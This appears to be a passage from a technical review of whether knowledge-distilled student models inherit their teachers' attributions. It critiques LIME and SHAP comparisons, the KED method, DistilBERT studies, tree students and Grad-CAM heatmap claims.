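| Jensen–Shannon | 87.65 | 5 | 0.0212 |
| Supervised contrastive | 86.02 | 1 | 0.0131 |
| Center | 87.45 | 2 | 0.0168 |
| Triplet | 87.35 | 4 | 0.0093 |
| Undistilled student | 86.53 | Not reported | Not reported |

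Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the low mismatch counts that the students' explanations remain largely aligned with the teacher's. The score is too lenient to support this. The printed algorithm skips any description for which the two lists have no word in common, so complete disagreement never counts as a mismatch. One shared word is enough to pass. If both lists include "spots", with weights of 0.20 and 0.18, the gap is 0.02 even if the other four words all differ. A word can even count for the disease in the teacher and against it in the student and still pass, since weights of 0.10 and −0.04 differ by only 0.14.

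The fixed threshold also favours students with small attributions. Except for the triplet-loss student, the number of mismatches never falls as the average SHAP value rises, from 1 mismatch at 0.0097 to 5 at 0.0212. The cosine student's low count may therefore mean only that its attributions were small.

The algorithm doesn't specify which class LIME should explain. By default, the standard LIME software for text explains the second class on the list, which in this dataset is white feces disease. Most of the mismatches occurred in descriptions of that disease. If the team used the default, the words in descriptions of the other nine diseases would usually have had weights near zero in both networks, so those descriptions would have passed automatically.

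Even if the mismatch counts are accurate, they are not enough to rank the losses. If six mismatches were divided at random between the Jensen–Shannon and cosine students, the split would be five to one or more uneven about one time in five. The supervised contrastive student ties for the fewest mismatches, although its loss may not have used anything from the teacher.

LIME results for the undistilled student would show how much agreement arises without distillation. That agreement is likely to be high, because a simple network using only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 88.98% accuracy, almost as high as the best distilled student. Individual words are evidently almost enough to identify the disease, so separately trained networks could easily rely on many of the same ones.

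### Why larger SHAP values don't mean closer agreement

The team computed SHAP values only for the students, averaged their absolute sizes, and treated a higher average as stronger attribution. This average does not compare the students with the teacher. Suppose the SHAP values for "white" and "spots" are 0.4 and 0.2 in the teacher, 0.2 and 0.1 in one student, and 0.2 and 0.4 in another. The second student has a larger average than the first (0.3 against 0.15), and its average equals the teacher's. But it ranks the two words in the opposite order from the teacher, and its cosine similarity with the teacher is 0.8, while the first student's is 1.

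A student's confidence also affects the average. Because SHAP values add up to a change in output, a student that gives its predicted disease a probability of 0.95 will tend to have larger values than one that gives it 0.6. The cosine loss ignores the overall size of the logits, so the student trained with it may have been less confident and had smaller SHAP values as a result. Measuring agreement with PhoBERT would require its SHAP values for the same words and disease.

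The paper's evidence on faithfulness is better. For all seven losses, removing the words LIME ranked highest for a student lowered the student's accuracy and confidence much more than removing random words did. This test is easy to pass because many random words are irrelevant to any disease, but the result does indicate that LIME found words the students depend on. An aquaculture expert also judged the highlighted words consistent with known symptoms, which is the textual counterpart of localisation. The paper did not test whether an audit of the teacher, PhoBERT, applies to the student, which it could have done by deleting the teacher's top words from the student's input.

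### BERT and its smaller versions

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) compares explanation methods on DistilBERT, a distilled version of the language model BERT, but does not compare DistilBERT's explanations with BERT's. Almost none of the methods correlated strongly with each other on DistilBERT, and they agreed substantially less than on a BiLSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence. The lower agreement doesn't show that distillation damaged the explanations, because the two networks have different architectures. Running the same methods on BERT would help separate the effect of distillation from that of architecture.

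*AD-KD* (2023) applies explanation matching to language models by training a small model on the teacher's integrated gradients scores for each token (a word or part of a word). As with images, convincing evidence of preservation would require tests on new sentences and with an attribution method not used in training. The earlier finding that a small BERT's attributions matched sentiment labels better after distillation doesn't provide this evidence, because it concerns localisation.

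### Teachers that explain groups of features

Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, build the explanation into the teacher's architecture. Their method, Knowledge Explaining Distillation (KED), divides the features into M groups, called superfeatures. A separate small network predicts the class from each group alone. If the groups are independent within each class, Bayes' rule combines these predictions:

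$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{\prod_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x_m)}{p(y)^{M-1}}$$

For example, a classifier of network traffic might have one group for packet sizes and another for timing. If two classes are equally likely beforehand, and one group gives the first class a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.6, the combined probability is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. The student uses the same groups. Its loss compares its final output with the labels and the teacher's final probabilities, and an extra KL term compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for each group.

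For tabular data, the team puts features that interact strongly into the same group. It measures interaction with second derivatives, which show how much one feature's effect on an ordinary network's output depends on another feature.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that log p(y | x_m) is the Shapley value of group m in a game where each group adds its log-probability to a total. The proof is short because a group adds the same amount whichever groups came before it. SHAP would normally give different values. With ten equally likely classes, a group that provides no information gets log 0.1, or −2.3, instead of zero. Subtracting log p(y) from each group's value would correct this.

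### Whether ordinary attributions are an undefined target

The team designed this teacher because they consider ordinary attributions unsuitable for training a student. The same feature value can receive different scores in different samples, so the team argues that the function from features to explanation is "simply undefined".

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a model returns x₁x₂, and removing a feature sets it to zero. The Shapley value of x₁ is x₁x₂/2, which is 0.5 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0). No function of x₁ alone can return both values, since x₁ is 1 in both cases, but the student receives the whole input, and x₁x₂/2 is a function of that. By the team's reasoning, the model's prediction would be undefined too, because it also changes from 1 to 0 while x₁ stays the same. Sampled Shapley values can vary between runs on the same input, but this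 is noise around a definite value.

Attributions lose information when each is reduced to a function of its feature alone. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) distils neural networks into students that add up one curve per feature, and compares these curves with other explanations. On a bike-sharing dataset, predictions rebuilt from individual SHAP values had a root mean squared error of 0.37, compared with 1.02 for global curves. On loan scores, the errors were 1.99 for individual SHAP values and 5.10 for global curves. Individual SHAP values can reflect interactions with other features, and a student that takes those features as input can learn these interactions.

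Results in the later version of the KED paper, *Harnessing Teacher's Explanation for Improved Knowledge Distillation*, also count against the argument. The paper tests e²KD, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed to match individual heatmaps. That method beat ordinary distillation in 23 of 24 comparisons on three image datasets, by an average of about 0.4 percentage points. Many of these gains are small enough to be chance individually, but an undefined target shouldn't help so consistently. KED was more accurate than e²KD in all 24 comparisons, so KED may still be the better method for accuracy.

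### What the explanations add in KED

An ablation in the later version tests the explanations separately from the rest of the method. The teacher is a wide residual network, and the student is a ResNet8 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet20 for the other two datasets. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 88.68 | 69.66 | 52.47 |
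| KED, teacher's predictions only | 89.15 | 70.57 | 54.82 |
| KED, teacher's explanations only | 88.97 | 69.35 | 53.43 |
| KED, both | 89.38 | 71.36 | 54.94 |

Using networks divided into groups raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points even without the explanation term, and adding that term raised it by only another 0.1 to 0.8 points. On the full network-traffic dataset, the only real tabular data in the experiments, a student trained without distillation reached 74.1% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for ordinary distillation and 75.8% for KED.

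All of these results measure accuracy. Chowdhury's team didn't report how closely the student's group probabilities matched the teacher's on test data, although the KL term in the loss already measures this. The comparison would be especially useful for the student trained only on predictions, because the team expects the shared structure to let that student learn each group's contribution anyway. With images, even a perfect match wouldn't show which pixels the student used, because the groups are sets of channels inside the network.

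When data are scarce, an extension of KED creates artificial inputs by combining groups of features from different samples, such as packet sizes from one connection and timing from another. The interventional rule evaluates networks on similar mixtures, so training a student to match the teacher on these inputs could limit how far their Shapley values differ. With 2,000 training samples of network traffic, the artificial inputs raised the KED student's accuracy from 63.6% to 65.5% but lowered the ordinary student's from 60.6% to 59.0%. Comparing both students' Shapley values with the teacher's before and after adding these inputs would test whether agreement improved.

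### Decision trees as students

For tabular data, the student is often a decision tree or an ensemble of trees. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) distils large pretrained models into small ones, including LightGBM, a tree ensemble. The LightGBM student kept 98.8% to 99.6% of the teacher's ROC-AUC and was about 26 times faster than the fastest teacher. ROC-AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a student could match the teacher's score while relying on different features, for example blood pressure instead of age.

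*Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* used a neural network to label extra data equal to 25% of the original dataset, then trained decision trees on the enlarged set. Across tree depths from 4 to 12, entropy within the leaves was 6.5 points lower on average than in ordinary trees. Lower entropy means that customers in the same leaf had more similar outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the trees used the same columns as the neural network.

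Researchers can't use gradient maps to compare a neural network with a tree distilled from it, because a tree's output changes only in jumps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. They can compare Shapley values if they use the same rule for removing features, the same background data and the same output scale for both models. The scale is easy to overlook, because software often computes Shapley values for log-odds in tree ensembles but for probabilities in neural networks. The comparison would also need a tree trained without distillation, since trees may favour different columns from neural networks even when they aren't distilled.

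### Overlapping heatmaps of medicinal roots

Researchers working on other applications sometimes infer from similar-looking heatmaps that a student has inherited its teacher's attention. In *Knowledge distillation-based rapid identification of Ligustici Rhizoma et Radix decoction piece varieties*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 7,363 photographs in six categories to train networks to distinguish a sliced medicinal root from similar-looking plants. The student, MobileNetV2, learned from VGG16, DenseNet169 and ResNet50 and reached 99.73% accuracy, compared with 89.33% without distillation.

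Hu and colleagues report that the student's Grad-CAM maps "largely overlapped" with the teacher's on the texture and edges of the slices, and conclude that the student inherited the teacher's ability to capture key features. They give no overlap score, and their figure has only one teacher column, although the student had three teachers. They also write that distillation made the maps more focused than the original MobileNetV2's, but the figure as they describe it doesn't include that network's maps.

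Some overlap is likely even without inheritance. The team photographed the slices in a light box, at a fixed distance and under constant lighting, so an accurate network had little besides the slice to use. To support the claim, the team would need to measure overlap across the whole test set and show that the distilled student's maps are closer to the teachers' than an undistilled student's are. Both students should also have the same training settings, but the baseline used a dropout rate of 0.5 and the distilled student 0.85, so distillation wasn't the only difference between them.

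The team could run a more specific test with its existing networks, because it also distilled a separate student from each teacher. If students inherit their teacher's attention, the VGG16 student's maps should resemble VGG16's more closely than the ResNet50 student's maps do, and the reverse should hold for ResNet50. If both students resemble both teachers equally, the overlap probably comes from the photographs or from training on the same task.
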